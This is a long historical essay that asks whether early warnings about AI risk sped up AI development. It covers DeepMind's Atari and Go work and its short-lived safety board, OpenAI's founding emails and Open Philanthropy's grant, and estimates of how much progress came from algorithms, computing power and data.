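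The program used a method called Q-learning, which Chris Watkins had developed in 1989. A neural network looks at the screen and predicts, for each possible action, how many points the player will go on to score. After each action, the program calculates a better estimate and trains the network towards it:

target = points scored now + γ × highest value predicted for the next screen

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes later points count a little less than immediate ones. Suppose the program hits a brick in the game *Breakout* and scores 1 point, and the network predicts that the best next action is worth 10. With γ at 0.99, the target is 10.9. If the network had predicted 8 for the action that hit the brick, training raises that prediction toward 10.9.

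Successive screens in a game are almost identical, so a network that learns from them in order keeps overwriting what it has just learned. DeepMind's researchers made the program store its past experiences and train on a random sample of them, a technique known as experience replay. The target also depends on the network's own predictions and moves whenever the network changes, so they calculated it with a copy of the network that they updated only occasionally.

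In December 2013 the team reported results on seven games, with the same program design for each. The program outperformed every earlier method on six games and a human expert on three. In *Breakout* it learned on its own to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball along the top.

DeepMind then turned to Go, a board game with 361 possible opening moves and far too many possible games for a computer to search. Its program AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to search only a small fraction of the possible lines of play. The networks learned from games between strong human players and from games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in South Korea. In Mallaby's view, the match took AI from "total nerd obscurity" to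 something close to notoriety.

Today's language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, did not develop directly from either program. Other researchers at Google developed the transformer architecture, and OpenAI did the most to show how much language models improve with scale. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force, and the LessWrong reviewer thinks DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling around 2019.

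Reinforcement learning is a more indirect connection. Developers now use it to train language models further after they have learned from text, and Mallaby credits the two kinds of training together with producing systems that can plan and reason as well as recall facts. DeepMind did much to show that reinforcement learning could work with large neural networks. But both techniques were older than the company, and other groups were already working on them. DeepMind probably brought the combination forward by a few years at most, and for much of that time no language models were good enough to benefit from it.

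### What the concern for safety achieved

In 2014 the founders used their strong position to ask Google for unusual terms: an independent board to oversee the ethics and safety of their technology, a ban on military uses, and control over their own research from London. Google agreed to all of them. According to 9to5Google, which reported on the *1843* article, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would give the board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might create. On paper, this was a remarkable concession from a company paying hundreds of millions of dollars for the laboratory.

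The terms achieved little. The board met once, Google never published its membership, and the company's broader AI principles took its place. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended what seems to have been that meeting, heard DeepMind's plans and then helped to found a rival. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The ban on military work also weakened, and in 2024 DeepMind researchers circulated an open letter protesting against Google's military contracts. Hassabis has since said that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He may be right, but the view is convenient for him because he got the resources he wanted and lost the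 safeguards.

Shane Legg led DeepMind's work on AGI safety while also helping to run a company whose purpose was to build AGI. The summary at tianpan.co describes him as the first person at a major AI laboratory to hold such a role. His small group of safety researchers worked beside a much larger group building increasingly capable agents. They could study real systems and talk to the people who made them, and in 2017 some of them helped OpenAI develop training from human feedback. But the company was using far more people and money to shorten the time they had before AGI was built. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much the safety researchers learned that they could not have learned at a university.

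Hassabis also had a larger safety plan, which was to bring the best AI researchers together in one secluded project, something like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would need to cut corners to beat a competitor. If this had worked, DeepMind's early lead might have been worth a good deal of acceleration, since the leaders could have slowed down near the end. The plan required everyone else to join or stay behind, and OpenAI's founders did neither. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable. The LessWrong *Book review* doubts this and argues that Musk and Altman started the race for reasons that had little to do with outside pressure.

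### Later judgements

Some of the people involved thought at the time that the danger was close. In a 2014 comment that appears in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind*, Musk wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was advancing. He thought something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He praised the leading companies for taking great steps towards safety but doubted that they could contain what they built. If he believed this, he had helped pay for a project that he expected to become dangerous very soon, although he may have thought that investing would give him some influence over it.

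Yudkowsky no longer thinks any of the companies should continue, including the one he helped. When the New York Times reporter asked whether he was rooting for one of them, he answered that "every last one" of them "should be shut down". Thiel now opposes him. In a 2025 lecture, according to recordings described by Gizmodo, Thiel said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

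Mallaby is more sympathetic to Hassabis, who says AI is dangerous but continues to make it more powerful. Mallaby suggests that Hassabis would not improve matters by leaving to become a physics professor at Princeton, since other companies would carry on and he would lose his influence over them. This is a reasonable defence of staying at Google DeepMind in 2026, when it has several strong competitors, but a weaker one of founding the company in 2010, especially if, as Mallaby thinks, nobody but Thiel would have paid for it.

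## The founding of OpenAI, 2015 to 2017

The claim that warnings about AI backfired is more plausible for OpenAI than for DeepMind. Hassabis would have wanted to build AGI whatever Yudkowsky wrote, whereas OpenAI's founders cited the danger of AGI as a reason to build it. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, announced OpenAI in December 2015 with Elon Musk and several well-known researchers. It was a non-profit that promised to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

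Altman may have been partly teasing, since Yudkowsky had become one of the company's fiercest critics. Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The collection is incomplete, because each side in the lawsuit published what helped its case, and Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that more exhibits came out "piece by piece" at the trial. But the founders wrote the emails before they fell out, so the emails are better evidence of their motives than anything they have said since.

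### The decision to build

Yudkowsky's ideas probably reached the founders mostly through Bostrom. In 2002 Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, but his 2014 book *Superintelligence* was mostly about how it could go wrong. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that have nothing to do with human welfare, and that the first project to build one might gain a permanent lead. The book became a bestseller, with an endorsement from Bill Gates on the cover. Musk recommended it to his followers in August 2014 and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In early 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

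Bostrom meant the point about the first project as a reason not to race. Yudkowsky had similarly written in 2008 that the future of intelligent life might depend mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross a certain threshold. But readers who believe this and trust themselves more than their rivals can conclude that they should build such a mind first.

Altman came close to this conclusion in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", structured as a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class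 requirement".

Altman gave no argument in the email that AI was unstoppable. Even if it was, a second laboratory would not necessarily make it safer, and could have made the first one hurry. Altman had another option, because he and Musk were already discussing an open letter about regulation. In June he suggested delaying the letter until the laboratory was under way. He could then present it as the thoughts of someone building the technology, and he expected more people to support it.

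Ngo, who later worked at OpenAI, uses the May email as his main example of "jumping down the slippery slope". He means that someone thinks an outcome is so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and then becomes one of the main people bringing it about. One reader discussing Ngo's history found this too kind, and thought Altman simply saw a chance to gain power and took it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's warnings explain less of OpenAI's founding if Altman was insincere in repeating them and wanted to run an AI laboratory anyway. Even then, repeating them brought in Musk and helped recruit the researchers. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that the new staff were ready for DeepMind's counteroffers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

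### Musk's fear of DeepMind

Musk had invested in DeepMind, failed to stop Google from buying it, and been unimpressed by the meeting of its safety board. He has also blamed Larry Page. In an interview quoted in the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives*, the speaker, apparently Musk, says Page did not take AI safety seriously enough and wanted to build something like a "digital God". One commenter doubted that this was the real reason and thought Musk would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead of him.

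Musk's private emails suggest that his fear was real, though he may also have had other motives. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, who managed the new laboratory, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. A few days earlier he had written that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that AI still lacked key ideas and that the field was doing "pretty badly with language". Sutskever was right, and Musk had started a race with DeepMind when it was much further from its goal than he thought.

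The founders also feared what one person might do with AGI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". By the summer of 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had the same worry about Musk, who wanted control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI. They insisted on an agreement that no single person would ever have absolute control of AGI. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI* quotes an email in which they told him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk left in February 2018, and in 2023 he founded another competitor, xAI.

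A 2017 passage from Brockman's journal, which a LessWrong reader found among the court documents, shows what the founders were thinking. Brockman expected they would soon look back on the days "when enemy was just DM", meaning DeepMind. Musk did not want to pave the road to hell with good intentions. Sutskever thought they should not create an AGI before making it act in people's interests. So two years after the launch, the founders had understood the warning and were planning to go faster.

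### Openness and the early critics

OpenAI's name referred to a second idea, that spreading AI widely would prevent any one company or person from controlling it. Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in his essay *Should AI Be Open?* that openness helps careless developers as much as careful ones. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, and AI can go from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, then publishing everything lets someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build the unsafe kind first.

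On 2 January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to the essay and warned him that openness was no panacea and that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. The sender's name is redacted in the published copy, but the same LessWrong reader of the court documents identifies him as Hassabis. If so, the warning came from the competitor with the most to lose, though it could still have been correct.

Sutskever conceded most of the point, answering that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In his view, the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The founders did not hide this completely, since Brockman wrote in a draft answer for Wired that March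 that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Still, Alexander was criticising a policy the founders already regarded as temporary, and their reply did not address the danger of a race.

In a 2017 post called *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Ben Hoffman, a blogger in the rationalist community, argued that donors had responded to warnings about AI with money that made the problem worse. His main concern was an arms race. If OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence at all, he argued, OpenAI's existence made a race with DeepMind more likely, and its publications would help groups that cared less about safety.

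Jacob Hilton, who had worked on language models at OpenAI, partly defended the company in a 2022 post on common misconceptions about it. He agreed that most of its research was capabilities research, but denied that its leaders dismissed existential risk or were unaware of the dangers of a race. He could point to the company's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

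This shows that OpenAI's leaders had thought about racing, but Hoffman's critics needed to show more, because he was writing about effects. The charter's promise applies only near the end of a race, not in the years before, when each laboratory hires, publishes and spends more because the other does. OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help, and anyone who had founded it because Google seemed unfit to build AGI was unlikely to decide that Google was careful enough.

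Few other public criticisms appeared before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) admits that he strongly downvoted one of them, a post by Adam Shimi, probably because he was afraid that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and says he is now horrified by this. One person's memory proves little about the whole community, but it suggests that the silence of those years is only weak evidence that people approved.

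### Open Philanthropy's grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the safety movement's largest donor, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research the money would pay for. It wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. The announcement also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

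The reasoning depends on the laboratory going ahead even without the money. Musk had told his co-founders to announce $1 billion in commitments, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He had also promised to cover whatever others did not. The $30 million was 3 per cent of $1 billion, and it seemed a cheap way to buy influence over a project that would happen regardless.

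OpenAI never received the full billion dollars. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million, while its other donors together contributed over $90 million. Open Philanthropy provided about 22 per cent of the total and up to a third of the money that didn't come from Musk. Ngo reaches a similar figure and treats the grant as another case of jumping down the slippery slope. The grant also came when OpenAI urgently needed computers. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. One year's instalment of the grant would have covered more than half of these costs.

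OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant, since its founders were already planning a for-profit company to raise far more. They might have started that company sooner, or had less money for a year or two. So the harm from the money itself was probably small, but larger than Open Philanthropy had reason to expect when it compared its grant with a billion dollars.

The value of the board seat is harder to judge. OpenAI's founders had planned from the start to give the board power over safety. In an email of November 2015, which OpenAI has published, Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. But a board's formal power depends on whether staff and investors accept it. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the employees supported him, and he returned within days. Open Philanthropy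 could not have known in 2017 that this would happen, though it could have learned that DeepMind's safety board had met once and then disappeared.

The other drawback was that the money could have gone elsewhere. In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI, and gave university groups nearly $10 million in total. Ngo thinks newcomers learned from this to regard OpenAI's kind of work as alignment research. Dai's objection that MIRI was also planning to build an AGI applies here too, though MIRI was spending far less on computers.

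### Whether warnings attract people who race

A participant in the 2026 discussion of Ngo's history argued that the more people learn how much AGI matters, the more certain it is that some will try to build it first. Some listeners accept that AGI will be powerful but not that it will be dangerous. Others accept both, and decide that the best way to reduce the danger is to build AGI first and then use the influence that brings. The participant thought the founders of AI companies were a mixture of these two kinds.

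The argument can hold even if few listeners react this way. If a thousand people hear the warning and 990 do nothing, nine study safety and one founds a laboratory, the founder may have more effect than the nine safety researchers. Capabilities work also pays better and can make people rich and famous, while those who respond to the warning by holding back are hard to see. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, wrote in the comments on Ngo's post that his colleagues had thought of several ways to get more out of language models in early 2023 and kept quiet about them. The group got almost no credit for this and struggled to find money and keep its staff.

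The participant concluded that if any effective warning attracts racers, the people who gave it may not have made a mistake, because no other way of raising the alarm would have had much better results. Ngo thinks there was a better way. Yudkowsky also recruited people through a long novel set in the world of Harry Potter, which appealed to people who liked to reason and gave them no prestige. Ngo considers it much more successful than approaching billionaires at finding people who could think clearly about alignment. Few of its readers could have paid for a laboratory, so the novel was also less likely to attract racers.

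The best-developed reply comes from 307th, a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter, who accepts almost all of the critics' claims for the sake of argument. 307th assumes that theorists can solve alignment without advanced systems to study, that this will take decades, that founders worried about AI risk have brought superintelligence one to five years closer, and that only a complete stop can save humanity. Even then, 307th argues, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei have made a stop more likely. Without them, the leading laboratories would have been Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders would have told the public that the risk was science fiction. Instead, the heads of leading AI companies have said that AI might kill everyone, and campaigners often quote them.

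If Facebook had led the field, the people building AI would probably have said less about its dangers. In 2016 a New York Times journalist asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". Yann LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, dismissed such fears for years.

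The reply is weaker for OpenAI alone, because 307th's scenario removes all three safety-minded companies at once. If Musk and Altman had dropped their plan in 2015 and everything else had stayed the same, DeepMind would still have existed, and Hassabis and Legg already accepted that the risk was real. The public would have heard the warning from one leading laboratory instead of two or three, and that laboratory would have had less competition.

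Even a company with worried founders may not speak openly about the risk. A former member of DeepMind's policy and communications staff, who started in 2018, recalled in a comment on Ngo's post that the company coached researchers to dismiss talk of existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers rather than the top, which somewhat supports 307th's view, because a company whose leaders agreed with those managers might never have changed. But for some years DeepMind told its researchers to say roughly what 307th expected Meta to say.

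307th also expected that no one would achieve a complete stop, so any benefit from the credibility has to come from something less, such as regulation or a slower pace. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a 2026 essay by the long-standing effective altruist henryaj, notes that the leaders of nearly all the main laboratories now call for some agreement to slow or pause. A critic can answer that there would be less to slow down if the founders had not started.

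### Reassessments since 2024

henryaj's own view is close to Hoffman's. The essay compares people who worried about AI with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in the 1930s that a chain reaction could make a bomb. He first withheld his findings and urged colleagues to do the same, and only pushed for an American bomb when he thought that Germany was building one. In henryaj's view, the AI safety community went straight to the second step although it was not obvious that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training language models. The essay concedes that all of it might have happened anyway.

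Secrecy was a more realistic option for Szilard, because few people understood his idea. By 2015 hundreds of groups were publishing on deep learning, and OpenAI's founders could not have kept it secret. The two cases are more alike in their rivals. Germany's project never came close to a bomb, and DeepMind was nowhere near AGI in 2016, but in both cases people went ahead partly because they feared the competitor would win.

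One reader of Ngo's history remarked that it is easy to say alignment researchers sped up capabilities, but asked how the balance would look if there had been no public effort on alignment at all. Ngo did not try to answer. He said his main complaint was that the community's leaders had produced the opposite of what they had said they wanted, and that this should make people trust them less. When Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, asked for a more careful account of the benefits, Ngo replied that he did not think anyone could reliably evaluate such counterfactuals.

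Marks agreed that work like his tends to make AI more commercially valuable, but he listed ways things could be worse: present systems could be doing much more damage, and their written reasoning could be impossible to monitor. Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of this to luck.

Ngo's answer is reasonable if the question is whom to trust, but it does not settle whether the warnings did harm. He also argues that when two groups are each doing something bad, neither is excused by the fact that the other would have done it alone. That argument is about blame, and it leaves open how much difference either group's actions made.

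Without any public effort, OpenAI would not have existed, DeepMind might have started later, and *Superintelligence* would not have alarmed Musk. Google and Facebook would still have had growing amounts of data and ever cheaper computers, so they would probably have built similar systems some years later, with hardly anyone trained to ask how the systems might go wrong. Whether that world is safer depends on how quickly a field of alignment research could have formed once the systems existed.

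### The same researchers elsewhere

The emails contain direct evidence about where OpenAI's first researchers would otherwise have worked. In February 2016 Brockman listed competitors' offers. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, and DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Members of OpenAI's founding team received $275,000 plus some Y Combinator stock. Almost all of these people would have stayed in AI research, most at a large company with more computers.

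Musk wanted to recruit others who had not finished a degree but were "obviously brilliant", and some of them might not have found such a good position elsewhere. OpenAI also drove up pay for other AI researchers. The day after the launch, it raised each founding team member's pay by $100,000 because DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. High salaries attract students to a field, but Google and Facebook were already bidding against each other for researchers in 2016, so OpenAI was responsible for only part of the increase.

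OpenAI had little computing power in its first two years. In July 2017 it had 55 employees and 600 graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train neural networks. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000 and Facebook 15,000 to 20,000. He was guessing at competitors' numbers, but even if he overestimated Google Brain's tenfold, OpenAI had only 6 per cent as many processors as Google Brain. If OpenAI had closed at the end of 2017, its own research would hardly have changed the date of AGI.

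According to the same email, universities were becoming a less realistic alternative by 2017 because researchers could now combine many processors to run one large experiment faster. Until shortly before then, nobody had been able to do this, so a university could keep up with Google on the experiments that mattered most. Without OpenAI, a researcher who wanted to work on large models would increasingly have had to persuade managers at Google or Facebook to pay for the work.

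OpenAI's effect on its rivals may therefore have been larger than the effect of its own early work. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's training algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. The more important effect came later, through a researcher who changed labs. DeepMind's leaders thought an AGI would have to learn by acting in some kind of world, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. In Mallaby's account, which Ngo quotes, this changed when Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and told his new colleagues to "up their game". He knew OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than any it had released. In 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model.

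The journalist Karen Hao goes further in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), arguing that the race to build enormous models could only have started at OpenAI, with its billionaire founders, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo is very critical of the company but disagrees, because computing power was getting cheaper every year and somebody would eventually have tried. Both can be partly right. Cheap computing means that someone would have built large language models within ten or fifteen years anyway, but it doesn't determine whether they arrive in 2020 or 2024. DeepMind had the money and staff to build them earlier and chose other projects, which suggests that OpenAI's different beliefs sped up their arrival by at least a year or so.

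How much of this the warnings caused depends mostly on Musk. A laboratory like OpenAI would have been hard to start without his money and his reputation among researchers, and he would probably not have been interested if he had thought AI was harmless. Altman might have founded some other AI company later, since investors were becoming keen on deep learning. Suppose the warnings made it 50 percentage points more likely that something like OpenAI would exist by 2016. If OpenAI, including its effect on competitors, brought AGI forward by a year, the warnings account for an expected six months of that. If the effect was only a month, they account for about two weeks, roughly the same as the estimate for Yudkowsky's help to DeepMind.

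## Deep learning outside the safety-minded labs

DeepMind and OpenAI did only part of the research behind today's AI systems. Much of the rest came from university groups and from companies that wanted better search engines, translation and photo software. Few of the researchers there gave any thought to AGI, and fewer still had heard that it might be dangerous. If capabilities research in those years did serious harm, these researchers probably did most of it.

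### Neural networks on graphics chips

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, a program shows the network an example, measures the error, and adjusts each connection slightly according to how much it contributed to that error. Several groups discovered in the 1980s that this method could train networks with several layers, but networks with many layers gave disappointing results. By 2000 most researchers had given up on neural networks. Metz (2021) writes in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that those who continued often replaced "neural network" in their papers with a term less likely to offend other scientists.

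The networks mostly needed more data and far more computing power, and the computing power came from chips made for video games. These graphics chips, or GPUs, do many simple calculations at once to draw a scene, and training a neural network takes the same kind of calculation. According to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), researchers could at first program a GPU only by rewriting their calculation as drawing operations, and several did so. In 2007 the chip-maker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its chips, which made the work much easier.

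*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, mentions GPU networks from 2004 and 2009, but his own group in Lugano, Switzerland, soon went further. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three standard tests, including an error rate of 0.35 per cent on handwritten digits. Later that year the group won a contest for recognising traffic signs with an error rate of 0.56 per cent, about half that of the human test subjects and a sixth that of the best method without a neural network. The group's *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, published in February 2012, reported new records on six benchmarks. Schmidhuber is not a neutral historian, because he has long complained that other people get too much credit for deep learning, but the contest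 results don't depend on his opinion.

### AlexNet

The Swiss group had mostly worked with small images. ImageNet was a much larger collection, with over 15 million photographs from the web, and its makers paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. In an annual contest that began in 2010, entrants used about 1.2 million of these photographs to train programs to sort images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two students of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, entered the network now known as AlexNet.

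AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers. Its first five layers looked for small patterns anywhere in the image, and three more layers combined what they found. Its units used the function

output = max(0, input)

which made training several times faster than the smooth curves common until then. To stop the network from memorising its training images, the students showed it shifted and mirrored copies of them and switched off units at random during training. The whole process took five or six days on two gaming cards.

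The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. By this measure AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2017 reprint of their paper with a new prologue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call the change that followed "overdue". They also report how much several of their techniques helped. Using the second chip for a larger network, for example, lowered the error rate by only 1.2 percentage points, so a rival with one chip and a less refined design could probably still have beaten every older method.

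*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits the improvement in image recognition to both large labelled databases and powerful GPUs. Anyone could have bought the GPUs, and the ImageNet contest supplied the images. The Swiss group had a suitable method by 2011, so somebody would probably have produced a similar result within a year or two. Once the result was public, other researchers quickly copied the approach. According to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the number of contest entrants using GPUs rose from 4 in 2012 to 110, almost all of them, in 2014.

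### The bidding for Hinton's group

Days after the AlexNet paper came out, the Chinese company Baidu offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his two students for a few years. Other companies were already calling, so Hinton created a company with three employees and no products, and auctioned it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left at about $22 million. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because he wanted to work at Google.

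Google could offer Hinton computers as well as money. Peter Norvig, a research director there, told MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. A year later Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, to head its research centre, and Amazon set up a research laboratory, according to a machine learning researcher writing on the blog Marginally Interesting (2014). *Million-dollar babies* (2016), in the Economist, reports that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010.

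The auction, which Metz compares to a starting gun, made executives pay attention. Kai Yu, the researcher who had alerted Baidu, thought his superiors learned from the bidding how important deep learning would be. But Baidu had made a large offer before the auction. If Hinton had refused to sell, the companies would have hired his students or his competitors and might have lost a few months.

### The transformer

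In 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer. Until then, most language programs used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. The most successful kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Because a recurrent network has to process the first 99 words before the hundredth, it makes poor use of a chip that does thousands of calculations at once.

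A transformer processes all the words of a training text together. For each word, an operation called attention scores how relevant the other words are, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information from those words. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", a well-trained model gives "trophy" a large weight when processing "it".

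Researchers in Montreal added attention to recurrent networks in 2014. In May 2017, a month before Google's transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that also avoided recurrence but relied mainly on convolutional layers, the kind used in AlexNet. So Google had at least one close rival in the effort to stop processing text word by word. OpenAI adopted the transformer almost at once. According to Big Think, an OpenAI scientist told Wired that the transformer had brought more progress in two weeks than the previous two years had.

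### Computing power, algorithms and data

To estimate how much such inventions matter, researchers divide progress in AI into computing power, algorithms and data. They usually measure an improvement in algorithms by how much computing power it saves. If a new method reaches last year's score with half the computation, it is equivalent to doubling the available computing power.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

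error = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimate from the data. To represent better algorithms, they let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, as if newer models were larger than they are. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. By that estimate, algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the computing power used for leading models grew about a million-fold.

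Dividing the credit is harder, because the gain from better algorithms depends on computing power, and vice versa. Suppose that better chips alone would raise a score by 2 points, a better algorithm alone would also raise it by 2, and both together would raise it by 10. Whichever came second would appear to add 8. Ho and colleagues use Shapley values, which average each contribution over the possible orders and would give each 5 points here. With this method, they attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. In an earlier analysis of image recognition that they summarise, algorithms account for 25 to 70 per cent.

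Algorithms mattered more in the early years. In the same data, they account for about 41 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only about 7 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Sutskever makes a similar distinction in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), where he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling.

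Other estimates vary a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and finds when a newer model first matched an older one using less computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular inventions. In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment that combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of the earlier work and adds its author's guess.

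| Source | Method | Yearly saving in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | statistical model of published results | about 3× (1.5× to 64× with later data) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | statistical model; direct comparison of models | 6× (2× to 50×); 10× (2× to 400×) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | length of tasks completed | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) |
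| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated to large models | about 2.1× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | small experiments, not extrapolated | 1.57× (1.49× to 1.65×) |
| Epoch AI | author's judgement, including training after the first stage | 10× (2× to 50×) |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies often keep their computing budgets secret. The statistical models also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and the Epoch AI author, who worked on some of these estimates, concedes that this assumption could make one of them up to nine times too high.

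Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues this for improvements made since the field settled on its current kind of model. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment, better text collections cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 over six years, while better training methods cut it by only 3.7. But the models were small, and small models probably benefit more from carefully selected text. The experiment also started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the biggest change in design.

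Gundlach and colleagues included that change. Most of the inventions they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the inventions overlapped and together saved only a factor of 7.9. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with the size of the model. When the results are extrapolated to the amounts of computing used in 2023, the transformer accounts for a factor of 352 out of a total of 3,360, or 72 per cent on a logarithmic scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out a better balance between model size and amount of text. Together, the two advances account for 88 per cent. But the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than half as many as AlexNet, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude and could be badly wrong.

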